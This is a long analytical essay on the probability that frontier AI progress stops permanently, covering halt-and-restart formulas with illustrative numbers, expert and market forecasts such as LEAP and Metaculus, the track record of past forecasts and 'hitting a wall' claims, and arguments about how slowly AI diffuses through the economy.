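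### An illustration: halt, then restart

For permanent stagnation, a chain of two or three steps is enough. The numbers below are an illustration with invented inputs. Let h be the chance of a long halt, q the chance that a halt can never be undone, and r the yearly chance of a restart if it can. The chance that AI has stopped and is still stopped n years later is

h × [q + (1 − q)(1 − r)ⁿ]

If h = 20%, q = 10% and r = 5%, a halt that can be undone has a 0.95⁷⁵, or 2.1%, chance of lasting 75 years. The formula then gives 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.021), or about 2.4%. If the yearly restart chance, r, is 2%, the estimate rises to about 6%.

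Halving and doubling each input, while leaving the other two alone, shows how much each one matters:

| Input | Assumed value | Result if halved | Result if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a long halt | 20% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Chance that it can never be undone | 10% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Yearly chance of a restart | 5% | 4.7% | 2.0% |

By this test the three inputs are about equally important, but forecasters know much less about some than others. Two people who have studied chips, data and investment might disagree about whether the chance of a long halt is 15% or 25%, which changes the answer only from 1.8% to 3.0%. The few past halts had such different causes that the chance of a restart could plausibly be anything from 1% to 10% a year, which changes the answer from 10.5% to 2.0%. So the chance of a restart matters most in practice, at least when it could be low.

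When restarts are quick, most of the estimate comes from the chance that a halt can never be undone. At a 5% restart chance, such halts account for 2.0 of the 2.4 percentage points. Most public argument about AI "hitting a wall" is about h, the chance of a halt, but even a forecaster certain of a halt would get only a 12% chance of permanent stagnation under the other two assumptions.

### Average the outcomes, not the rates

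Suppose a forecaster can't decide between a restart chance of 1% a year and one of 9%, and thinks both equally likely. It is tempting to average them and use 5%, which gives a reversible halt a 2.1% chance of lasting 75 years. That is wrong by a factor of eleven. The right method works out each case first:

- at 1% a year, the halt has a 47% chance of lasting
- at 9% a year, it has a 0.08% chance

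The average of these is 23.6%. With h and q unchanged, the chance of a stop that lasts 75 years is then 6.2% rather than 2.4%.

The two methods differ because nearly all very long halts happen in the world where restarts are rare. In the other world, almost every halt ends within a few decades, so making restarts even more frequent there can't offset the long halts in the slow world. The chance that a halt lasts n years, (1 − r)ⁿ, is a convex function of the yearly restart rate r, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and the average of a convex function is never less than the function of the average. An even chance of a 1% or 9% rate gives the same probability of a 75-year halt as a single rate of about 1.9%.

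A forecaster who lived through the halt would also learn from it. After 30 years without a restart, the probability of the slow world would have risen from 50% to 93%, and the estimated chance of a restart in the next year would have fallen from 5% to 1.6%, even though the chance within each world had stayed the same. Under Lindy's law, the estimated chance of a restart also falls as the halt gets longer.

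Different causes of a halt are one reason why the restart rate is uncertain, so it helps to give each cause its own path. These inputs are invented too:

| Cause | Chance of a long halt | Yearly restart chance | Still stopped after 75 years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money or technical trouble | 15% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Worldwide ban | 4% | 2% | 22% | 0.9% |
| Catastrophe | 1% | 1% | 47% | 0.5% |
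| **Total** | **20%** | | | **1.5%** |

Money and technical trouble cause three-quarters of the halts but only a tenth of the stagnation. Well over half of the stagnation comes from bans, which cause a fifth of the halts. A forecaster with these views could therefore learn more about the probability of stagnation by studying treaties for a month than by studying scaling.

### Several models, one number

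The halt-and-restart formula is only one model. A forecaster might also extrapolate from stalled technologies, or build a detailed model of chips and research. Suppose three such models put permanent stagnation at 0.5%, 2.4% and 12%, and the forecaster trusts them 30%, 50% and 20%. The weighted average is

0.3 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 2.4% + 0.2 × 12% ≈ 3.8%

Nearly two-thirds of this estimate comes from the model the forecaster trusts least. When one model gives a much higher probability than the others, the forecaster's main remaining task is to decide how much weight to give it.

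Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives 2.1% here because a very low number pulls the result down. This can be sensible when combining judgments from people who each know something different. But if exactly one of the models is right, the rules of probability require averaging the probabilities themselves.

Each model's weight should change with evidence. The AI Futures Project's earlier model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group now thinks has happened. If a rival model had given it 20%, the rival's weight relative to that model should rise at least fivefold. However, success at predicting 2026 is only weak evidence that a model will predict 2100 well. Models that share data shouldn't count as independent evidence, since three curves fitted to METR's time horizons will agree with one another even if the time horizon is a poor measure.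 The estimate should also reserve some weight, perhaps a tenth, for the possibility that every model on the list is wrong.

Whether to give a single number or a range depends on how the estimate will be used. A bet or a budget needs a single number. Sanders sees no sense in putting a confidence interval around a probability, because the probability already expresses the uncertainty, and for these decisions that is right. But a range can show readers how the estimate depends on assumptions they may not share. Each end of the range should then be a probability given a stated assumption.

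With the illustrative inputs above, and a halt that begins just before 2040, a complete report might read: "I estimate a 7% chance that frontier AI stops improving before 2040 and hasn't improved again by the end of 2100, counting deliberate halts. This assumes a 20% chance of a long halt and a 10% chance that such a halt can never be undone. The estimate is 2% if a halt that can be undone has a 9% chance of ending each year, and 12% if it has a 1% chance. I think the two rates are equally likely." A reader who believes that governments would restart AI quickly can use the 2% figure, and one who thinks a long halt is half as likely can halve all three estimates.

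## What probabilities have forecasters given, and how have their forecasts fared?

Hardly any surveys have covered permanent stagnation, so anyone using a halt-and-restart formula has to guess most of the inputs. Forecasters are usually asked when AI will reach some level of ability, such as AGI. The probability they give to "not by 2100" can be very different from the chance that AI stops, but readers who want a probability of stagnation treat the two as the same.

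### What an 80% chance of AGI leaves over

The best current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. It asks the same people new questions every month and plans to continue through 2028. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that this may help researchers tell real changes of mind from noise, which one-off surveys can't do. According to the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also includes 60 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments on geopolitics, and about 1,400 members of the public.

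The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI system that anyone can buy and that costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The system must also beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. If the panel does reach that majority, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

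Those dates are easy to misread because they assume AGI arrives before 2100. Someone who thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050. The overall probability they give AGI wouldn't reach 50% until about 2057.

The other 20% covers many futures besides stagnation. In 2099, AI might do every office job better than nearly all professionals but cost six times as much as they do. It would then fail the definition, despite being far ahead of anything in 2026. An AI that mastered every occupation but one would also fail. Governments could ban the sale of AGI, or a catastrophe could leave nobody to vote. Half the panel might refuse to call any machine AGI, whatever it could do. The 20% also includes stagnation below the level of AGI, but panellists were not asked how much of it to assign to that outcome.

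The 80% includes futures in which AI reaches AGI, say in 2050, and never improves again. So the 20% is roughly an upper limit on permanent stagnation before AGI, not on permanent stagnation in general, at least for a panellist who trusts the panel to recognise AGI correctly. Such a panellist would put the probability of permanent stagnation before AGI at 2% if they thought it made up a tenth of the 20%, and at 10% if they thought it made up half.

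Earlier surveys show how much the remainder depends on the definition:

| Forecasters | Year | AGI by 2100 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 2026 | 80% | 20% |
| LEAP superforecasters | 2026 | 80% | 20% |
| Experts in the institute's 2022 tournament | 2022 | 85% | 15% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | 75% | 25% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | 2022 | 60% | 40% |

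In the 2022 tournament, 169 forecasters predicted threats to humanity. They froze their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only 12 to 15 experts answered the question about AGI, and the five who specialised in AI gave 87%. Under the tournament's definition, AGI would have arrived if Bostrom affirmed that it existed. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of …* reports the Good Judgment figure, which comes from a survey that used a different definition. The gap between 60% and 75% is therefore hard to interpret as a disagreement about AI.

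The tournament's organisers had the same problem with their own participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that about 30 superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey right after the tournament, which defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, 78 superforecasters gave it only a 13% chance by 2070. The second figure is lower even though its deadline is twenty years later. If the definition matters that much for 2070, a remainder of 20% for 2100 can't be precise to within a few points.

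### The slowest option on the form

LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, seemed to offer a more direct measure. It described scenarios of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress by the end of 2030, and the results circulated as a 28% chance of slow progress and a 23% chance of rapid progress. Someone looking for the probability of a plateau might well have used the 28%.

But the slow scenario describes a great deal of progress. AI in this scenario can write a literature review on almost any topic as well as a capable PhD student. It can complete about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, resolve most customer complaints, plan and book a week-long family holiday, and make a three-minute song as good as one from a major record label. It writes respectable short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting. Robots make coffee and load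 dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, so people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs. The scenario requires all of this to be about as cheap and reliable as human work, but doesn't require companies to be using it.

Respondents who expected less progress than this had no lower option. The question asked which scenario would best match reality, so "slow progress" covered everything from a total halt in 2025 to a future that fell a little short of the moderate scenario. The 28% therefore combines a plateau with several years of substantial improvement, in unknown proportions. One LEAP report author replied to critics that the question wasn't meant to capture extreme possibilities.

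Yarrow Bouchard, who first raised these problems, thought even the slow scenario was wildly optimistic and put the chance of AI reaching all of it by the end of 2030 well below 0.1%. Some panellists thought AI had already reached it in 2025. Parts of the scenario are now out of date. By November 2026, frontier AI could complete half of the METR tasks that take people about a work week, although those tasks are tidier than freelance jobs. AI had also found new solutions to many hard math problems.

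The 28% also wasn't a probability. Panellists had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why this matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it isn't. The expected share of votes is

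0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The institute scored answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer would be 36%, even though the expert gives rapid progress a 23% probability. With absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, which is the more likely of the two outcomes. Nobody can work out the 23% from either answer without knowing what the expert thinks of the panel.

Hardly anyone is likely to have done this calculation in the middle of a long survey. One superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question about probability instead, and titotal suspects that many others did too. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended asking about votes, saying that they can score the answers in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They also pointed out that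 their main findings didn't depend on this question. titotal accepted both points but would have asked for the plain probability as well.

The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids part of the problem because respondents give the probability of a majority rather than a share of votes. Their answers still reflect their beliefs about both AI and the panel.

### Markets on a fizzle

Two forecasting websites have asked about AI-Fizzle, the scenario in which AI progress stalls fairly soon and disappoints people. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) asks which world will describe the situation in 2050. In July 2025, its 230 forecasters gave AI-Fizzle 11.8%. A later version of the page, with 245 forecasters, lists only the three leading worlds, which total 74%. AI-Fizzle and the other unlisted world therefore share the remaining 26%. Neither can be above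 the third-placed world's 19%, so AI-Fizzle must have been between 7% and 19%.

On Manifold, where people bet play money, the numbers are much less stable. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* had AI-Fizzle at 10% in December 2025. A second market with the same five options, Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*, has had it at 6%, 0.7% and 20% at different times, with 50 to 70 traders. Its creator called it "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". These swings are too large to reflect changes in what people know about AI. A single trader can move a market this small, and others have little reason to correct the price, because neither market pays out until 2150. At 3% interest, a promise of 100 units in 2150 is worth about 2.5 units today.

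One Manifold user asked whether AI-Fizzle would include a future in which people stop trying because of a world war, and the rules don't settle this. Moderators will decide the outcome of the first market by opinion. The Metaculus figure is better because more people contributed to it and the question ends in 2050, but it measures disappointment with AI's impact, so AI could improve throughout the period and still count as a fizzle.

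LEAP measures impact in a similar way, using a scale from Nate Silver on which credit cards are a "technology of the decade" and electricity is a "technology of the century". In spring 2026 experts gave, on average, a 30% chance that AI would be less than a technology of the century by 2040, down from 37% nine months earlier. Superforecasters, who had been more sceptical, moved further than the experts.

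### Amodei's other 10%

Some individuals are much more confident than the panel. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, the head of Anthropic, how soon AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". Amodei gave it a 90% chance within ten years. He used "the end of the exponential" to mean that AI was close to this goal, not that progress was about to stall.

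Amodei explained the remaining 10%, which few forecasters do. He assigned about half of it to outside upheaval, such as turmoil at several AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories. He said this would cause a ten-year delay. The other half covered the possibility that AI won't fully master tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR or writing a novel. He was "almost certain" that a reliable path existed even for these tasks.

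Neither half is a probability of permanent stagnation, because a ten-year delay would end and an AI that mastered only verifiable tasks could keep getting better at them. Amodei also runs a company whose value depends on rapid progress, so readers may want to discount the 90%. LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster both left a 20% chance that AGI will not arrive this century, so they evidently disagree with Patel's claim, in his conversation with Amodei, that nobody disputes its arrival this century any longer.

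### Too slow on mathematics and money

We can't check the forecasts for 2050 and 2100 for decades, but the same kinds of forecasters have also made predictions that we can already check, and these give some indication of how much to trust the longer-range forecasts.

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own from LEAP. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and that AI experts had done better but were still too slow. Epoch AI examined a different group, the 421 people who entered a survey on what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Many were young AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The two reviews include the following results, along with some from *AI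 2027*, the scenario published in April 2025:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (Epoch AI's 421 forecasters) | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% (the 421) | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% (the 421) | 80.9% |
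| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% (*AI 2027*) | 74.5% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion (the 421) | $30.4 billion |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. LiveCodeBench Pro has competitive programming problems, Cybench has hacking challenges, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems. The revenue figures are annualised, meaning they show a year's revenue at the current rate.

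The accuracy of FrontierMath forecasts depended heavily on who made them. The 421 survey respondents predicted the score at the end of 2025 almost exactly, perhaps because the survey attracted people who already expected fast progress. In LEAP's first waves, only 23% of experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached the score he expected in 2030 more than three years early.

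The largest forecasting errors were about unsolved problems in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had reported a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd had given that outcome a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

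Forecasts of time horizons went out of date even faster. In the eighth wave, LEAP's three groups predicted that the longest horizon at an 80% success rate would reach between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted about six hours by the end of the year, and in October still thought this was on track. If he is right, the horizon would pass eight hours around March 2027, even at the old pace of one doubling every seven months. The median superforecaster expected eight hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

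LEAP's experts also expected worldwide private investment in AI to reach $260 billion in 2030, but American investment alone passed that level in 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% looks slow, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 32% after three more doublings. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his forecasts became more accurate.

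A forecast that AI would *not* do something has also missed. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten predictions of things AI would not do that year. The first, which its author held with 80% confidence, was that no AI without special training or help would play a video game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. In June Anthropic's Fable finished one of the Pokémon games in about 50 hours, and by August the author considered the prediction falsified. One miss at 80% confidence is weak evidence of overconfidence, since a well-calibrated forecaster should miss one in five such predictions.

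### Too fast on dates and daily life

People who run AI companies made the opposite mistake. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that tracks bold predictions, counts this as a miss, along with Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. It had settled only five forecasts by September 2026, and four of them had predicted progress too soon. The fifth, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true.

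Some of these verdicts depend on how one reads the prediction. In March 2025, Amodei said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. The website counts that as a miss, but Amodei told Patel that it had come true at Anthropic and some other companies. Todd's rule of thumb is that when a company leader predicted something within six months, it happened within six to eighteen months. That delay would be a serious problem for someone planning a product launch, but not for someone asking whether AI will stagnate this century.

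*AI 2027* also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, assessed it in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on its measurable predictions had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a development expected after ten months would take about fifteen. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. The result depends on the averaging method, and weighting each prediction equally in February would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Software benchmarks and company valuations lagged behind the scenario, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of it.

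Time horizons show how hard such grading can be. They had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained a mistake. In its November 2026 update, the group moved its main forecasts much earlier.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most of the others correctly expected that AI wouldn't have large effects on employment or total output by now. The 421 forecasters in Epoch's review overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Forecasters can therefore greatly underestimate how quickly AI's capabilities will improve while correctly predicting, or even overestimating, how soon AI will affect the economy and public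 opinion.

### Four times AI was about to hit a wall

People have announced the end of progress often enough that these claims have a record of their own.

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that larger neural networks would keep making unreliable guesses, and recommended combining them with older methods that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and the much stronger GPT-4 the following March. Models did keep making things up, as Marcus expected, and he has since argued that models which write and run programs are a version of the combination he recommended. But he was wrong to dismiss as "pure fantasy" a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics. Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people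 who predicted this correctly.

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the leading laboratories were getting disappointing results from larger pretraining runs, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to The Information, OpenAI's next big model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The reports were largely accurate, and OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a lukewarm response. But in December 2024 OpenAI had announced the reasoning model o3. Epoch AI records that the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 24%, and the best on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 72%.

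Pretraining may really have hit a wall for a while. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, though they were very unsure. Amodei said the same month that pretraining was still bringing gains. Either way, progress at the frontier continued because developers had found something else to scale up.

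The most detailed of these forecasts is the "bear case" that Thane Ruthenis published on LessWrong in March 2025. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to make language models reliable at certain fixed tasks, but to generalise poorly to work whose results are hard to check. Ruthenis also expected larger models to bring modest gains and impressive benchmark scores that overstated their abilities. Several readers put the probability of this overall picture at 60 to 70%.

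Part of Ruthenis's bear case has held up well. METR still finds models weakest where success is a matter of judgment. But the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the solutions AI had found to hundreds of open mathematics problems by October 2026 were more than hollow benchmark scores. The bear case also never predicted that AI would stagnate. Ruthenis thought that someone would find a better approach, probably in the 2030s, and that by default the resulting AI would kill everyone within a year.

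OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and in The New Yorker the computer scientist Cal Newport raised the possibility that AI might not get much better. The disappointment was partly due to OpenAI releasing new models so often that GPT-5 was only a small step up from the model of a few months earlier, though it was a large one from the original GPT-4. Fifteen months after the release, the best models had a time horizon of about a work week, roughly 17 times as long as GPT-5's, though METR had changed its tasks in between.

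A University of Pennsylvania curve from February 2026 showed AI progress as already past its turning point. Less than two weeks later, a new model exceeded the ceiling that the curve implied.

As in the AAAI survey, most of these claims were about a method, and several were partly right about it.

### How far does the record reach?

Forecasters' repeated underestimation of AI progress is evidence against an early plateau. The clearest numbers come from the 2022 tournament, where forecasters gave probabilities for outcomes that we now know. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports their predictions of scores on three language-model benchmarks and of the year in which AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the actual benchmark scores probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and the actual Olympiad year 2.3%. Experts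 gave the benchmark scores 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the Olympiad year 8.6%.

By Bayes' rule, what happened favours the group that gave it more probability. Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, who had expected faster progress. This overstates the evidence because it treats the four results as independent. They all depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one result than to four. If they amount to a single result of average size, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. The right ratio is probably between these figures, which is enough to make a forecaster take fast near-term progress more seriously.

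Experts don't always underestimate technological progress, though. In the same tournament, both experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Adjusting every technology forecast toward faster progress would have made these forecasts less accurate.

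We also can't use the record to decide whose long-range views to trust. The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions settled so far and the risks to humanity they predicted by 2100. Epoch found something similar over a shorter period. Among its 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

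One reason is that extending the current trend, the best method for short forecasts, stops working over long periods. In the tournament, a simple algorithm that extended the trend beat the typical individual forecaster, and even the whole group's combined forecasts didn't beat it. But it would be a mistake to extend the trend in training computation to 2100. Forecasters looking that far ahead have to judge politics, economics and the limits of physics, and their success in predicting benchmark results is little help.

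Forecasters' revisions fit this pattern. In 2022, superforecasters gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2050. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave it an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, with a median date of 2047 if it does, which implies a little over 40% by 2050. Although the definitions and some of the forecasters were different, the estimate for 2050 roughly doubled after three and a half years of startling progress, while the probability of no AGI by 2100 fell only from 25% to 20%.

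## What does a long list of applications still to come show?

People who doubt that AI could be near a dead end often list things they still expect it to do, such as cure diseases, put robots in homes and run whole offices. Such a list can be used to make two different arguments. The first, the backlog argument, is that companies would have years of work left in building products from today's models even if the models never improved again. The second, the wish-list argument, is that AI will do everything on the list, so it can't have reached a dead end.

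Only the wish-list argument is about the frontier. The backlog argument, which people easily confuse with it, is about diffusion and can be true while frontier AI stagnates.

### The backlog argument

*The AI Plateau* (gentic.news, 2026) quotes a March post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. He wrote that "we really could stop AI development right now" and AI would still transform a substantial portion of white-collar work over the next five to ten years, as people in each industry worked out how to use it.

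The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more developed version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They argue that inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt the products happen at different speeds, and that the large economic effects will take decades. They present this as their median outcome and give no probabilities.

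Narayanan updated the theory in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology). The slowest stage is adaptation, when organisations reorganise around a technology, and Narayanan thinks it has hardly started even in software. AI agents are unreliable, old computer systems are hard to connect to them, professionals have never written down much of what they know, and regulations forbid some uses. Better models won't quickly remove these barriers. For the same reason, Narayanan expects people to remove them gradually "even without model improvements", perhaps over a couple of decades.

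Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that AI progress will stop. When the disappointing release of GPT-5 drew new readers to their essay, they wrote in a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that this was strange because a single product update is poor evidence about where AI is going.

A technology can keep spreading long after its most obvious measure of performance has stopped improving, as air travel did. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised about as fast as airliners do now. Airlines carried roughly 100 million passengers in 1960 and more than 4 billion in 2019. Someone in 1960 would have been right to predict decades of growth in jet travel, but wrong to infer from it that airliners would get faster. Airliners did become safer and more fuel-efficient, which helped them spread.

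The backlog argument is therefore a good answer to someone who expects AI-Fizzle, in which AI's impact disappoints. It gives no reason to think permanent stagnation more or less likely, except through the backlog's effect on funding.

### Forty years of electric motors

The usual precedent for slow diffusion is electricity. In a 1990 paper, the economic historian Paul David asked why computers hadn't yet made the economy much more productive, and compared them with electricity. According to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, inventors had a working light bulb in 1879, but around 1900 only 3% of American homes used electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. A summary of David's paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, puts the motors' share at about half by 1920, about 40 years after the first power stations opened.

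The layout of factories caused much of the delay. A steam-powered factory had one engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. As History News Network explains, owners stacked the floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor kept the belts and gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. Rearranging the machines often required a new building, and few owners wanted to abandon one that still worked. Narayanan expects similar disappointment for companies that treat AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers.

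But electrical engineers kept inventing throughout those 40 years. The first power stations sent direct current over short distances, mainly for lighting. Practical alternating-current motors, long-distance transmission and much cheaper power came later. If the technology had stopped improving in 1881, factories would have had little worth adopting. The history shows that diffusion is slow, but not that it continues when invention stops. Mollick and Narayanan's argument also depends on today's models already being good enough, closer to the motors of 1900 than to the lamps of 1881.

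Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum company iRobot, estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer. Technologies that reshaped the whole economy did so only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. In between, there is often a gold rush in which major improvements arrive every six months or so, and people who assume that everything else will move that fast make bad predictions.

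One of Brooks's readers suggested that these periods are getting shorter, especially with generative AI. Brooks replied that people in every earlier case also thought their time was different. His warning is fair, but we can also check how fast AI is spreading.

### How far has AI spread?

AI has reached people much faster than electric light did, though trying a chatbot doesn't require wiring a house. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people in a survey said they used generative AI by May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. Most of them use it lightly. Nearly 90% of users do so every week, but only a quarter, or about 16% of everyone surveyed, do so every day. Two surveys show use at work rising towards 50%, while another found a decrease.

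The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the whole change could take a century. The historian Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds the way people are adopting it so ordinary that it is boring. Brooks could fairly say that the decades-long part of diffusion has barely begun.

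Narayanan's account of software shows why heavy use can have modest effects. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, delivering and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, the work would take two-thirds as long, so an engineer could finish 1.5 times as much. That is a large gain, but far less than the tenfold one someone might expect from watching an agent write code.

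Unreliable agents are another obstacle. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose steeply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company can hand those tasks over. But if it has a 30% chance of failing at any task, someone has to check all of its work.

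This weakens Narayanan's claim that the barriers lie outside the laboratory, because reliability depends partly on the model. If models stopped improving, companies would have to make agents reliable with checks and surrounding software alone. They could probably do this for many routine jobs, but we don't know how many.

### When products pay for the next model

Diffusion can help fund research at the frontier. During a plateau, sales could keep growing for years as more companies adopted existing models, and AI companies could spend the profits on looking for a way past the plateau. Those profits would matter because research still relies heavily on investors, as the AI100 panel's doubts about returns suggest.

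Suppose a company sells $100 billion of AI services a year. It spends $60 billion running the models and $10 billion on other expenses, which leaves $30 billion for research. Once the frontier stops moving, competitors catch up and the price falls by a quarter. If sales volume stays the same, revenue drops to $75 billion and only $5 billion remains for research. Even if the lower price doubled sales volume, and with it the cost of running the models, the company would have $20 billion left for research, less than the original $30 billion.

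So AI's users could prosper during a plateau while its developers have little money for research. A company with little competition could keep its profits, but it would have less reason to spend them on a better model. If the next attempt cost $200 billion, neither company in this example could pay for it out of one year's sales.

General Motors and Google's owner both had large revenues from other products, but only Google's owner was still willing to spend money on driverless taxis. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes how General Motors stopped the service of its subsidiary Cruise in late 2023, after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian, and disbanded Cruise a year later. Google's owner, which earns most of its money from advertising, has funded Waymo since well before 2012, when Brooks first rode in one of its predecessors.

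Investors can also fund research long before product sales do. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *AI to ROI News & Analysis* that Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading in November 2026. Investors who buy such shares are partly paying for applications that don't exist yet. A long list of future applications can therefore help keep progress going if enough investors believe in it, though they may not keep believing in it.

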